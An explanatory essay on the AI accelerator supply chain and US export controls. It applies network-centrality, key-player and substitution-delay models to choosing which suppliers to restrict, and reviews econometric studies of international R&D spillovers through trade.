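# Central suppliers in the AI chip supply chain: knowledge flows and the effect of export controls

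## The AI chip supply chain and the rules that restrict it

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the matrix arithmetic used to train and run large machine-learning models. Nvidia, an American chip designer, sells most of them. Making one requires software, machines, materials, memory and factory work from companies in the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and at several steps the whole industry buys from one to three firms. Governments use this dependence as a policy tool. Since 2019 the United States has restricted what such firms may sell to Chinese customers, which customers' machines their engineers may repair and, in some cases, whom they may teach. The Netherlands and Japan have added controls on lithography machines, which print chip patterns with light, and China has limited exports of metals that chipmakers need.

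Do the firms at the centre of this supply chain also gather technical knowledge from their many partners and pass it on? And would a government slow the spread of frontier AI (the ability to train and run models near the best available) more by restricting the best-connected suppliers than by restricting the less connected ones?

Both questions are hard because people use "central" for three properties, and a supplier often has one without the others. Some suppliers have many links to other firms, which network researchers measure with centrality scores. A supplier with a low score is peripheral. Some are chokepoints, meaning that a buyer who loses one cannot find or build a substitute in time. Some are knowledge hubs, which take in technical knowledge from many firms and pass it on to many more.

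The Taiwanese company ASE packages chips for customers across the industry, but a designer of ordinary chips could switch to Amkor in the United States or JCET in China, the other large packagers listed by MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy. China's gallium refineries are close to irreplaceable, but buyers learn nothing about chipmaking from the metal. A university group that publishes a better transistor design can teach every chipmaker without supplying any of them. ASML, the Dutch lithography firm, has many partners and no rival for its best machines, but evidence is needed to determine whether it also spreads knowledge.

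### One accelerator, from design software to data centre

Nvidia designs chips such as the B300, which was produced in growing numbers during 2025, and leaves the manufacturing to others. Its engineers lay out the circuits with electronic design automation (EDA) software, a market led by the American firms Cadence and Synopsys. Designers can also license ready-made circuit blocks, or core intellectual property, from firms such as Arm, which is based in Britain and has a Japanese owner. The other large American designers of accelerators are AMD, Google and Amazon. The best-known Chinese designer is Huawei, with its Ascend series.

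The finished design goes onto photomasks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern. Japanese and American firms make most of the advanced ones. The chip itself starts as a polished silicon wafer, typically from a Japanese supplier such as Shin-Etsu or Sumco. In the factory, or fab, a deposition tool lays a thin film on the wafer, a track coats it with light-sensitive resist, a scanner projects the mask's pattern onto the resist, and etching and cleaning tools carve the pattern and remove the debris. The fab repeats this cycle for each layer. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, a guide to market data from about 2021, lists Applied Materials and Lam Research of the United States as the leaders in most kinds of deposition, Japan's Screen and Tokyo Electron as the leaders in tracks, and Lam, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron as the leaders in etching.

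ASML alone makes the newest scanners, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. One step down are immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners, which ASML sells alongside a much smaller Japanese competitor, Nikon. The older machines still matter a good deal: SMIC, a Chinese foundry, reportedly used DUV equipment to make the seven-nanometre chips in Huawei's phones. (A foundry is a company that manufactures chips designed by others.)

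*Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of market concentration from minerals to cloud computing, explains why losing an input can be dangerous even when it costs very little. An input's share of a chip's cost is θ = px/C, where p is the input's price, x is the quantity in each chip and C is the cost of making one chip. A one percent rise in the input's price raises the chip's cost by about θ percent. If gallium made up 0.01 percent of a chip's cost, doubling its price would raise that cost by only about 0.01 percent. The formula does not apply to a cut-off, because a chipmaker that needs gallium cannot make the chip without it. The amount buyers spend on an input is therefore a poor guide to the harm its seller could do by withholding it.

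TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, fabricates the B300's logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Only SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make HBM in large quantities. TSMC then mounts the logic and memory side by side on a thin silicon wiring layer, in a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). The B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, more than twice as much as Nvidia's earlier H200, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). By the end of 2025, memory accounted for about two-thirds of what the four big American designers spent on chip components.

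The step that limits output can change within a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, found that packaging was the bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. Memory then became the bottleneck, and the group expects that shortage to last through 2027. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even for the ASML machines that go into them. The supply chain is closer to a web, because ASML equips the memory makers as well as the foundry, and TSMC handles two of the steps.

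The finished accelerators go into servers, and the servers into data centres that also need networking equipment, cooling and a lot of electricity. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the largest cloud businesses, and many AI developers rent computing from such firms. According to Akimitsu, a new power plant in the United States typically waits about five years for a grid connection, so a buyer with plenty of chips may still lack the electricity to run them.

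### Four things that can spread separately

"Diffusion" of frontier AI can mean the spread of finished chips, the capacity to make them, the knowledge behind that capacity, or trained models.

Finished chips move through sale, resale and smuggling. A Chinese company can also use chips without importing them, by renting time on accelerators in a third country.

Capacity means working factories with their tools, spare parts and staff. The Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix both own plants in China. A factory in a country is therefore weak evidence that the country's own firms could run it, let alone build another.

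Some of the knowledge is in documents such as drawings, software and process recipes. Much of it is tacit, meaning skill that people or teams cannot fully write down, and it moves with them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Huawei sold its Honor phone business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020 and reportedly moved some of its research teams to Honor. The American restrictions on Huawei did not cover Honor, which then resumed technology licensing and partnerships with foreign firms.

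Trained models are stored as files, so once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers set during training), anyone with enough hardware can copy and run it. Chinese developers work under the tightest limits on chips, yet in July 2026 their open-weight models drew about 66 percent of activity on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models. Akimitsu reports this figure and warns that it comes from a single platform. Even so, it shows that models can spread widely from a country that cannot freely buy the best chips.

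A rule that stops one of these four flows may not affect the other three, so a claim that export controls "slowed diffusion" is unclear unless its author says which flow slowed.

### How the controls work in law

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the US president authority over exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the controls. Whether a seller needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, who will receive it and how they will use it. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of items and an Entity List of foreign organisations that it regards as a threat to American security or foreign policy.

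The standard officials use to judge license applications matters as much as the need to apply. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS assumes it will refuse an application. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) notes that some lawyers describe this as an effective ban. Under case-by-case review, a sale has a real chance of approval. In January 2026, BIS moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China, on condition that an independent laboratory in the United States tests the chips first.

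**Foreign-made products.** TSMC makes its most advanced chips in Taiwan, beyond the ordinary reach of American export law. US rules extend to such goods in two ways. One applies when a foreign product contains more than a minimal share of American content. The other, the foreign direct product rule, looks at how the product came to exist. Under BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, the version that covers AI chips works as follows:

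1. A chip passes the production test if it is the direct product of listed American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant in which an essential piece of equipment is itself such a product. An American etching machine in a Taiwanese fab is enough.
2. The chip must also be of a controlled type, which in practice means a powerful accelerator or a related part.

A chip that meets both conditions falls under American jurisdiction wherever it is going, even if it never enters the United States. In 2024 the rule covered only chips bound for certain countries or for companies based in them. Its scope is now worldwide, and BIS kept it so in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Whether the seller then needs a licence depends on the destination and the buyer. A licence is required anywhere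 in the world if the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. In December 2024 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking tools, including foreign tools containing chips that nobody could produce without American technology.

A **know-how restriction** limits the sharing of technical data, training, servicing or skilled work, rather than the shipping of goods. The Commerce Control List has separate entries for technology, so emailing a process recipe abroad can require a licence, just as shipping a machine can. BIS's *Export*, the legal definition of the term, also covers releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which is called a "deemed export". SLAC's *Deemed Export*, guidance for staff at a Californian research laboratory, lists reading plans, conversation and hands-on training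 with controlled equipment as forms of release. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that the law treats the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a chip engineer from China has since become a Canadian citizen, showing that engineer a controlled drawing counts as an export to Canada.

A separate rule, *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), requires US persons to get a licence for certain work even when the goods are wholly foreign and otherwise outside American law. The rule covers shipping items, authorising or assisting shipments, and servicing, which includes installation, maintenance and repair. It applies when the US person knows that the items will help develop or produce chips at a Chinese-owned plant that makes advanced-node chips (roughly,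 logic of the 16-nanometre generation or finer, and comparable memory). For certain listed tools, the shipping limits apply whatever the end use, but the servicing limits apply only at plants that make advanced chips. Licence applications generally face a presumption of denial.

The rules have wide exclusions. The limits on supplying advanced plants do not cover ordinary packaging and testing or clerical work. More important, the rule exempts individual Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or a listed partner country, unless a firm from China or another embargoed country owns most of the company. It therefore most affects Americans who work for Chinese chipmakers. Public information and technology that arises from fundamental research are also exempt, so the university group with the published transistor design does not violate the rules.

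Software licence keys fall between goods and know-how. Chip design software often stops working when its key expires. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) confirmed that a key, including a renewal, is classified the same way as the software it unlocks. BIS can therefore restrict renewals to cut off a customer who installed the software years ago.

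### The main rules since 2019

- **May 2019:** BIS adds Huawei to the Entity List.
- **2020:** BIS extends the foreign direct product rule to chips that any firm makes for Huawei with American technology, software or equipment.
- **October 2022:** BIS controls advanced AI chips and the tools to make them, adds two foreign direct product rules and restricts work by US persons.
- **2023:** China requires licences for gallium and germanium exports. In October BIS adds more chipmaking tools and revises the thresholds for AI chips.
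- **December 2024:** BIS adds HBM, further tools and 140 Chinese organisations to its controls. China bars exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, a ban now in suspension until 27 January 2027, according to People's Daily's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).
- **January 2025:** BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and some model weights, which it never enforces. A second rule, in the Federal Register (2025), sets checks for foundries and packaging firms that handle advanced chips.
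- **May to July 2025:** BIS requires licences for sales of chip-design software to China, then drops the requirement.
- **September 2025:** BIS extends its restrictions to affiliates of listed companies. It suspends the rule in November, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the pause to 10 January 2027.
- **January 2026:** BIS opens H200 sales to China to case-by-case review.
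- **April 2026:** Members of Congress introduce a bill, the MATCH Act, to tighten tool controls and align Dutch and Japanese rules with them, as FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026) reports.
- **November 2026:** The Department of Commerce's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* requires licences for chips bound for data centres, anywhere, that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", per Morrison Foerster; at about 15,800 units for each H200, that is some 760 chips. The rule also adds licence requirements for five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, and abolishes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control category for model weights.

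## What network theory predicts when one supplier is cut off

When a government bars a supplier from selling to certain customers, it removes links from a network of buyers and sellers. Economists and sociologists have formulas for the resulting damage, most of which start with a score for the supplier's position in the network. The common scores disagree even in a very small network. They also leave out how long a buyer needs to find another supplier, and the effect of export controls depends heavily on that time.

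### Three scores for one small supply chain

Suppose a lens maker, L, sells to a scanner maker, S. S sells scanners to two foundries, F1 and F2. Both foundries sell chips to a distributor, D, and D resells them to four customers.

The simplest score is degree, a count of direct links. Let g_ij equal 1 if firm i sells to firm j, and 0 otherwise. Firm i's degree as a supplier is the sum of g_ij over all j, which is its number of customers.

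Betweenness centrality measures how often a firm lies on the shortest paths between other firms:

B(v) = Σ σ_st(v) / σ_st

Here σ_st is the number of shortest paths from firm s to firm t, and σ_st(v) is the number of those that pass through v. The sum covers every pair of firms other than v that a path connects. D has four firms upstream and four customers downstream, so it scores 4 × 4 = 16. S is an intermediary only on paths from L, which lead to seven firms beyond S, so S scores 7. The foundries lie between two firms (L and S) and five others (D and the customers), which makes ten pairs. Each pair is connected by two equally short paths, one through each foundry, so each foundry gets half a point per pair and scores 5. L scores 0 because no path between other firms passes through it.

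Katz–Bonacich centrality counts all of a firm's onward paths and gives the longer ones less weight:

b = (I − aG)⁻¹ · 1

In this formula, b is the list of scores, G is the table of all the g_ij, I is the identity matrix, 1 is a column of ones, and a is a decay factor that shrinks the weight of each further step. A firm's score is 1 plus a times the sum of its customers' scores, so one can calculate the scores backwards from the end of the chain. With a = 0.5, each final customer scores 1 and D scores 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. Each foundry then scores 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5, S scores 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5, and L scores 1 + 0.5 × 3.5 = 2.75. In a network with loops, a has to stay below the reciprocal of G's largest eigenvalue, or the sum grows without limit. This version treats all links as equal, whereas the economist Ito uses a weighted version to study exporting countries.

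Suppose D's customers could find another distributor in a month, while S would need ten years to find or develop another source of lenses. Losing L would then do by far the most lasting damage, even though L ranks last among the five suppliers by betweenness and third by Katz–Bonacich centrality, behind S and D.

### The key player

Removing one firm also changes what the remaining firms do, and none of these scores takes that into account. Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006), in *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted*, derived one that does. In their model each player chooses how much effort to make, and effort pays better when the player's neighbours also work hard. In equilibrium, each player's effort is proportional to its Katz–Bonacich centrality. A planner who wants to reduce total effort as much as possible by removing one player should pick the one with the highest value of

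c_i = b_i² / m_ii

where m_ii, a diagonal entry of (I − aG)⁻¹, is the weighted count of paths that start and end at player i. This "intercentrality" adds a player's own centrality to whatever that player contributes to everyone else's.

The key player, whose removal lowers the total most, need not be the most central one. In the paper's example, player 1 connects two groups of five, and within each group everybody is linked to everybody else. Player 2 belongs to one of the groups and is also linked to player 1, so it has five links, while player 1 has four. With a = 0.1, player 2 has the highest centrality and is also the key player. With a = 0.2, player 2 still has higher centrality than player 1 (9.17 against 8.33), but removing it lowers the total by 40.33, while removing player 1 lowers it by 41.67. Indirect links matter more at the higher value of a, and removing player 1 disconnects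 the two groups. Applying the result to chip suppliers therefore requires an estimate of a, and the answer may change with that estimate.

Removing two players is harder to plan than removing one, because choosing the best target at each step may not produce the best pair. At a = 0.2, the best pair to remove is players 2 and 7, one from each group. A planner who removed the best single target and then the best one left would remove players 1 and 2. By the same formula, removing players 1 and 2 lowers the network's total from 91.7 to 35, while removing players 2 and 7 lowers it to 24.4. Governments usually add restrictions in rounds, so they can make this mistake even if they choose the best target in each round.

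For networks in which links run one way, as from seller to buyer, the formula replaces one of the two b_i terms with the weighted count of paths that arrive at i. The small supply chain then looks like this:

| Firm | Customers | Betweenness | Katz–Bonacich (a = 0.5) | Intercentrality (a = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, lens maker | 1 | 0 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| S, scanner maker | 2 | 7 | 3.5 | 5.25 |
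| F1 and F2, foundries (each) | 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 4.375 |
| D, distributor | 4 | 16 | 3 | 8.25 |

The key-player score also ranks the distributor first and the lens maker last. It measures the loss from removing a supplier, assuming the rest of the network stays the same. *Who is the Key Player?* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which applies the method to delinquency in American teenagers' friendship networks, calls this assumption reasonable in the short run because people need time to form new links. For longer periods, the paper has to model how the friendships would change. For a chip supplier, the short run lasts as long as the substitution time, which is a month for D and ten years for L.

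### Large sellers and indispensable inputs

Another branch of the theory covers how trouble at one supplier spreads through an economy. In *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues (2012) showed that independent shocks to many industries, which should otherwise roughly cancel out, need not do so when one industry supplies all the others, because a shock to that industry reaches the rest. Among 474 American industries in 1997, they found that a small number supplied a disproportionate share of the inputs.

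They also showed that counting a supplier's customers can miss a hub. Two economies can have suppliers with exactly the same numbers of customers, but if the large suppliers in one of them all buy from a single firm, that economy is much more exposed. In 2008 Ford's chief executive asked the US Senate to support its rivals General Motors and Chrysler, because the three companies shared so many parts makers and dealers that a collapse could have stopped Ford's factories within days. ASML is a similar shared supplier, since it equips both the foundries and the memory makers.

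These results give centrality some predictive value, but they depend on how easily buyers can substitute. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, a sector's influence is closely related to its Katz–Bonacich score and equals its share of all sales. The production function is Cobb–Douglas, which means a firm can make up for less of one input by using more of the others. Suppose gallium entered chip production this way with an exponent of 0.0001, in line with a cost share of 0.01 percent. A chipmaker that lost 99.99 percent of its gallium would then lose less than a tenth of one percent of its output, far less than any real fab would lose.

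According to Hulten's theorem, a small shock in a competitive economy reduces output by the affected industry's sales share times its loss of efficiency. Baqaee (2025), in *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*, explains that this rule breaks down after a large shock to something buyers cannot do without, because the sales share itself rises. Oil sales went from about 2 percent of world output in 1972 to almost 8 percent in 1980, so an oil shock of a given size would have done four times as much damage in 1980. In EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda*, Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi compare American electricity producers with Walmart. Each has sales of roughly 3 percent of GDP, but anyone would expect losing the electricity producers to do more damage.

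Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built a production function for the opposite extreme. He named it after the small seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Production consists of n tasks, and q_i is the share of the product's full value that survives task i. Leaving out capital, expected output is proportional to

q₁ × q₂ × … × q_n

If ten steps each have a q of 0.95, the product keeps about 60 percent of its value. If a poor substitute lowers one step's q to 0.5, it keeps about 32 percent. If one q is zero, the output is zero however good the other nine steps are. In Kremer's variant with tasks in sequence, a later mistake destroys more value because it ruins all the work before it. Packaging is an example, since a failure there wastes finished logic and memory dies.

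In Kremer's model of workers' skill, a firm cannot replace one good worker on a production line with two mediocre ones, but it can run more lines. A chipmaker with low yields can likewise process more wafers, as long as it has the tools and someone covers the cost. Dallas's *Rethinking Export Controls*, a 2024 study of American controls on Chinese firms, describes how SMIC did this to make seven-nanometre chips on older machines, with low yields and state support. A poor replacement (a low q) therefore makes the product expensive, and production stops only when there is no replacement at all (a q of zero).

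### A rule for the delay

Time can enter directly. Let T be the substitution time for an input, and K the stockpile cover: how long the buyer can go on working with the stocks, spare parts and machines it already has. Then

delay = T − K, or zero if K is larger than T

If the buyer needs several inputs and works on all the replacements at once, the total delay equals the longest single delay. Suppose the lens takes ten years to replace and the buyer has two years' worth in stock. The cut then delays the buyer by eight years. Cutting off D as well adds no further delay, because the buyer will have found a new distributor long before it has a new lens.

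This is exact only if stocks remain usable while production is stopped. Software licences expire on fixed dates even when production is stopped, so separate stoppages can add up.

The value of K can differ greatly between inputs with similar market shares. American firms dominated both chip-design software and several kinds of deposition tool, so by market share Huawei, which needed the software, and SMIC, which needed the tools, looked about equally exposed. Dallas compares what happened to them. Suppliers could withdraw Huawei's short-term software licences almost at once, and its access to foreign foundries soon afterwards. Huawei's revenue fell by 29 percent in 2021. SMIC could keep running the machines it already had, and its quarterly revenue rose from 5.8 billion yuan in late 2019 to 13 billion three years later. The difference in cover is real, but the comparison is suggestive at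 best, because Huawei also lost Google's software, and SMIC benefited from a worldwide chip shortage, government money and Chinese customers that could no longer buy abroad.

Under the rule, a second cut is often wasted, though there are at least three situations in which it would help.

Uncertainty about replacement times is one reason that cutting off two inputs can cause a longer delay than cutting off one. Suppose each input would take either two or six years to replace, with equal odds, and the outcomes are independent. Cutting off one causes an expected delay of four years. Cutting off both causes an expected delay of five years, because the delay is two years only if both inputs can be replaced in two years.

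A second cut also adds delay if the replacements compete for the same engineers. Say the target loses its lens supplier and also a resist that takes two years to replace, with one year's stock in hand. With separate teams, the resist alone causes one year of delay and the lens alone eight, and the total is still eight. If one team has to do both jobs in turn, it should start with the resist, which runs out first. It then finishes the resist in year two and the lens in year twelve. With two years of lens stock, the total delay is ten years, two more than with the lens cut alone. Starting with the lens would make the delay eleven years. A target that can partly split the work would face a delay of between eight and ten years.

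Finally, the second supplier may sell something the target needs to build the first replacement, such as measuring equipment for polishing lenses. Cutting it off lengthens T itself. This is a good reason to restrict a peripheral supplier that would otherwise look unimportant, but identifying such a supplier requires knowing what the replacement project needs to buy.

The rule's weak point is T, which governments have to guess before the cut. The cut may also shorten T by giving the target's own firms a guaranteed market and a lot of public money.

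### Knowledge stays where it has gone

A factory uses up its resist and wears out its spare parts, but it does not use up what its engineers know. A simple way to write this is

H(next year) = (1 − d) × H + N

where H is a firm's stock of know-how, d is the share that it forgets or that becomes obsolete in a year, and N is what it learns in the meantime. Cutting off a supplier removes that supplier's contribution to N and takes nothing away from H. If a tenth of the stock became obsolete each year and the firm learned nothing new at all, it would still have 59 percent of it after five years. In reality its engineers keep learning from their own work.

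Knowledge also gains new sources as it spreads. If S has taught F1 how to get better yields out of a scanner, F1 can teach F2, and a later ban on S does not prevent that. Goods do not spread this way, since owning a scanner does not enable F1 to make another. Katz–Bonacich centrality describes the spread of know-how better than betweenness does, because knowledge can travel along every path at once while a physical good takes only one. The score measures how much could flow from now on, but a well-connected supplier that has taught its customers for twenty years may have a very high score and little knowledge left to withhold.

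How quickly the knowledge becomes obsolete therefore matters. Dallas gives the example of process design kits, the files that tell design software what a particular factory process can make. Foundries may update these kits every month for their newest processes, so a designer with a pirated copy of the software would have to keep pirating new versions and redoing work. At that rate of change, a know-how restriction works almost like a ban on goods. Skill in running a machine that will stay in service for fifteen years becomes obsolete far more slowly, so a government that wants to restrict it has to act before the training takes place.

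### Which governments can use a hub

A government can use a chokepoint only if it can give orders to the firm that holds it. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) offers a theory of when states can do this. Large networks tend to develop a few hubs with far more links than the other members. A state with authority over the hubs can cut adversaries off from what flows through them (the chokepoint effect) and monitor those flows to collect information (the panopticon effect).

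To exploit the hubs on its territory, a state needs legal power over them and domestic institutions that can use it. Where allies share the authority, it also needs their agreement. With its allies, the United States could both collect information from the messaging system that banks use to arrange transfers and cut other countries off from it. On the internet, it could collect information even without allied consent, but it lacked the domestic institutions to demand that other countries be excluded. In chips, much of American law, including the foreign direct product rule, is meant to create the missing authority.

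The theory relies on connectedness, which causes little trouble in banking. Banks join a messaging system because other banks use it, so the best-connected system is also very hard to replace. In the small supply chain, distributor D has the most customers but is the easiest to replace. However, D sees every sale, and the rule that makes foundries and packaging firms check who their customers are relies on a similar position. For chips, then, a high betweenness score may be a better guide to where a government should monitor sales than to which supplier it should cut off.

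Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, suggest why well-connected suppliers might still be hard to replace. Economies of scale and specialisation make a dominant country's suppliers better as more customers use them, and make other countries' suppliers worse substitutes. On this view, a firm such as TSMC could be hard to replace partly because it has had so many customers.

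In Clayton and colleagues' model, power also rises disproportionately as the dominant country approaches control of an input's entire supply. If demand for an input falls by only half a percent when its price rises by one percent, withholding half of the supply raises the price fourfold, and withholding nine-tenths raises it a hundredfold. The last independent supplier is therefore very valuable to the target. A restriction on ASML's immersion DUV scanners that left Nikon free to sell would lose much of its force, depending on how fast Nikon could expand. The same effect makes diversification a useful defence. Clayton and colleagues estimate that countries could gain much of the security they want by diversifying the sources of a few key inputs, with little loss of world trade.

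This work has limited implications for AI because its main application is finance, which it estimates to be the main source of American power, and because it concerns threats, which work best when the dominant country does not have to carry them out. In a separate article, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) model joint threats, in which a country coordinates several relationships so that a target risks losing them all at once. Controls on AI chips mostly deny the goods outright. T begins when a government cuts off supply, whereas a threat alone gives the target time to raise K. Clayton and colleagues find that a dominant country can gain by committing itself to limit coercion, since others will then stay in its network. That strategy suits a government that wants influence more than one that wants to slow a rival down for a fixed number of years.

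### Routes around the chain

Dallas objects to the way governments identify chokepoints. He argues that a large market share gives power over a target only if the inputs form a linear chain and the target must have the final product. Many technologies are closer to a set of modules that firms can rearrange, and he calls some apparent chokepoints "mirages". He lists four ways around them: redesigning the product, reaching the same goal at a different layer of the system, moving to open-source platforms, and taking the same people and skills into another industry.

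The delay rule can be extended to meet this objection. A target may have several routes to its goal, each with its own inputs. The input with the longest delay sets the delay for its route, and the target will choose the route with the shortest delay. If copying the lens would take eight years longer than the stockpile lasts, but redesigning the product to use older chips would take three years longer, the cutoff delays the target by three years. Making the lens ban stricter would then add no delay. A true chokepoint is an input that every workable route needs.

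Whether the objection succeeds depends on the buyer's goal, and some of Dallas's examples are stronger than others. Analysts have suggested that Huawei could build its 5G base stations around 28-nanometre chips instead of 14-nanometre ones. Tesla, which faced a shortage rather than a ban, said it rewrote its software within weeks to accept chips that were easier to get. In both cases the buyer wanted a working product and did not care much which chip was inside. Training a frontier model takes so much computing that older chips can substitute only in greater numbers and with more electricity, which becomes more expensive as the training run grows.

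Dallas's example of changing layers is a Chinese firm that trains its models in a data centre outside China. This gets around a legal barrier but not a physical one, because the accelerators in that data centre still come from TSMC and the three big memory makers. A government that controls those suppliers can close the route by requiring licences for chips sent to such data centres. A firm can instead move into another industry. Huawei expanded in cloud computing, power systems and software for cars, which helped it survive, but its survival is weak evidence that a policy meant to slow the spread of advanced computing failed.

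Dallas himself gives a counterexample in Android, which has open-source code. Android ran on 78 percent of mobile devices in China, although the government had blocked nearly everything else that Google makes. When Huawei announced its own operating system in 2021, engineers who examined it found that it was Android with small changes to the labels. Huawei planned a version free of Android code for 2024, about five years after the American restrictions began. Android is hard to replace because millions of users and app developers depend on one another through it, so in this case its centrality made it a chokepoint. Lenses and gallium don't connect users and developers in this way, and a government has to look for a substitute for each one separately.

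## Country studies: trade, research spillovers and central exporters

Economists have spent thirty years testing whether a country becomes more productive when its trading partners do more research, an effect called an R&D spillover. Most of this work treats all trading partners alike. Ito (2023), in *Centrality in Production Networks and International Technology Diffusion*, instead sorted exporting countries by their centrality and found the largest gains from trade with the most central ones. If that result is sound and carries over to chips, it supports the idea that the best-connected suppliers are also the best sources of knowledge. However, the result relies on a method that other economists have disputed since the 1990s.

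### Two stocks of research

The outcome in most of these studies is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that labour and capital don't explain. If two factories have the same workers and machines and one produces 10 percent more, its TFP is 10 percent higher.

Coe and Helpman (1995), in *International R&D Spillovers*, set the pattern with data on 21 OECD countries and Israel from 1971 to 1990. Their basic equation is

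log F_i = α_i + β_d log S_i^d + β_f log S_i^f

F_i is the TFP of country i, and S_i^d is the stock of research its own businesses have paid for. The constant α_i absorbs lasting differences between countries. S_i^f is the stock of foreign research, which they built by weighting each partner's stock by its share of country i's imports:

S_i^f = Σ_h (m_hi / m_i) × S_h^d

Here m_hi is what country i imports from country h, and m_i is its total imports from the countries in the sample. In 1990 about 76 percent of Canada's imports from these countries came from the United States, so American research makes up most of Canada's foreign research stock.

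The reasoning behind the weights comes from growth theories in which research creates new kinds of machines and components. A country that imports them can produce more with the same labour and capital, so it benefits from research it did not pay for.

Coe and Helpman estimated β_d at 0.097 and β_f at 0.092. A 10 percent larger stock of foreign research was therefore associated with about 0.9 percent higher TFP, nearly the same as for domestic research. When they multiplied the foreign term by imports as a share of GDP, they got a coefficient of 0.294. On that estimate, 10 percent more foreign research raises TFP by about 1.2 percent in a country whose imports equal 40 percent of GDP and by about 0.3 percent in one whose imports equal 10 percent.

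### Does it matter who trades with whom?

In *Are International R&D Spillovers Trade-related?* (1996, final version 1998), Keller kept Coe and Helpman's data but replaced the real import shares with random ones. He drew a number between zero and one for each pair of countries, converted the numbers into shares that added up to 100 percent, and reran the regression, repeating the process a thousand times. The average coefficient on foreign research was 0.157, compared with 0.092 using real trade, and the fit was better (an R² of 0.70 against 0.63). In one simulation, Canada imported more from Portugal than from the United States, and a two-step version of the test still gave the same spillover as real trade did.

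Coe and Hoffmaister (1999), in *Are There International R&D Spillovers Among Randomly Matched Trade Partners?*, replied that Keller's weights were hardly random. Twenty-one numbers spread evenly between zero and one add up to roughly 10.5, so dividing each by the total gives a typical share of about 5 percent, and few shares go much above 10 percent. A foreign research stock built with these weights is close to a simple average of the other countries' research. When they drew random weights by other methods, the spillovers disappeared.

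They were right about the weights, but Keller's main objection still holds. A simple average did at least as well as the real import shares, so Coe and Helpman's regression could not show whether countries learned from their suppliers in particular or from the world in general. One likely reason is that TFP and research both grew in most of these countries for two decades. The equation has a constant for each country but does not control for worldwide trends, so almost any measure of foreign research that grows over time will be correlated with productivity.

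Coe, Helpman and Hoffmaister (2008), in *International R&D Spillovers and Institutions*, extended Coe and Helpman's earlier work to 24 countries from 1971 to 2004. They added Iceland and Korea. Korea's stock of business research grew about 4,660-fold over the period, while its TFP more than tripled. The coefficient on foreign research in the basic equation rose to 0.213, or 0.206 without the two added countries. Import weights and a simple average again gave very similar results when used separately. When both were included in one regression, the coefficient on the import-weighted measure stayed positive and the coefficient on the simple average turned negative. This favours import weights, but the two measures move so closely together that it is hard to tell which is better.

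Three other groups tried to settle the dispute by measuring trade differently.

Lumenga-Neso, Olarreaga and Schiff (2005), in *On 'Indirect' Trade-Related R&D Spillovers*, counted research that reaches a country through an intermediary. If Germany sells to Poland and Poland sells to Turkey, Turkey may gain from German research without buying from Germany. They found these indirect spillovers at least as important as the direct ones. This supports the view that trade carries research spillovers. It also helps explain Keller's result, because a country's direct partners matter less when it has enough indirect routes. The finding suggests that export controls that end direct trade with one supplier may leave much of the knowledge flow intact.

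A second group looked for unusually intense trade. Fracasso and Vittucci Marzetti (2013), in *The network of international trade and R&D spillovers*, used the same 24 countries and wrote the foreign term as

β_f log(S_all + ι × S_strong)

S_all is the sum of all foreign research, S_strong is the part done by countries with which the importer trades intensely, and ι is the extra weight given to S_strong. If ι is zero, everyone draws on one common pool, as in Keller's version. The estimate of ι was about 2.0 when intensity was judged by the value of trade, so research in a close trading partner counted about three times as much as research elsewhere. The estimate fell to 0.86 after adjusting for the size of the two economies, and to 0.55 when using only the trade that a standard model could not explain by size, distance or other lasting ties. The common pool was rejected in every case.

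This is the best evidence in the dispute that trade patterns matter, because the equation contains Keller's hypothesis as a special case, so the data can be used to test it against the alternative. The results also show that which countries count as hubs depends heavily on the measure. By the value of trade, the United States is at the centre of the network. After the adjustment for size, the United States and Japan move to the edge, and Belgium and the Netherlands become two of the best-connected countries. Both have large ports that handle goods for their neighbours, and this traffic, which has nothing to do with research, may account for some of their position.

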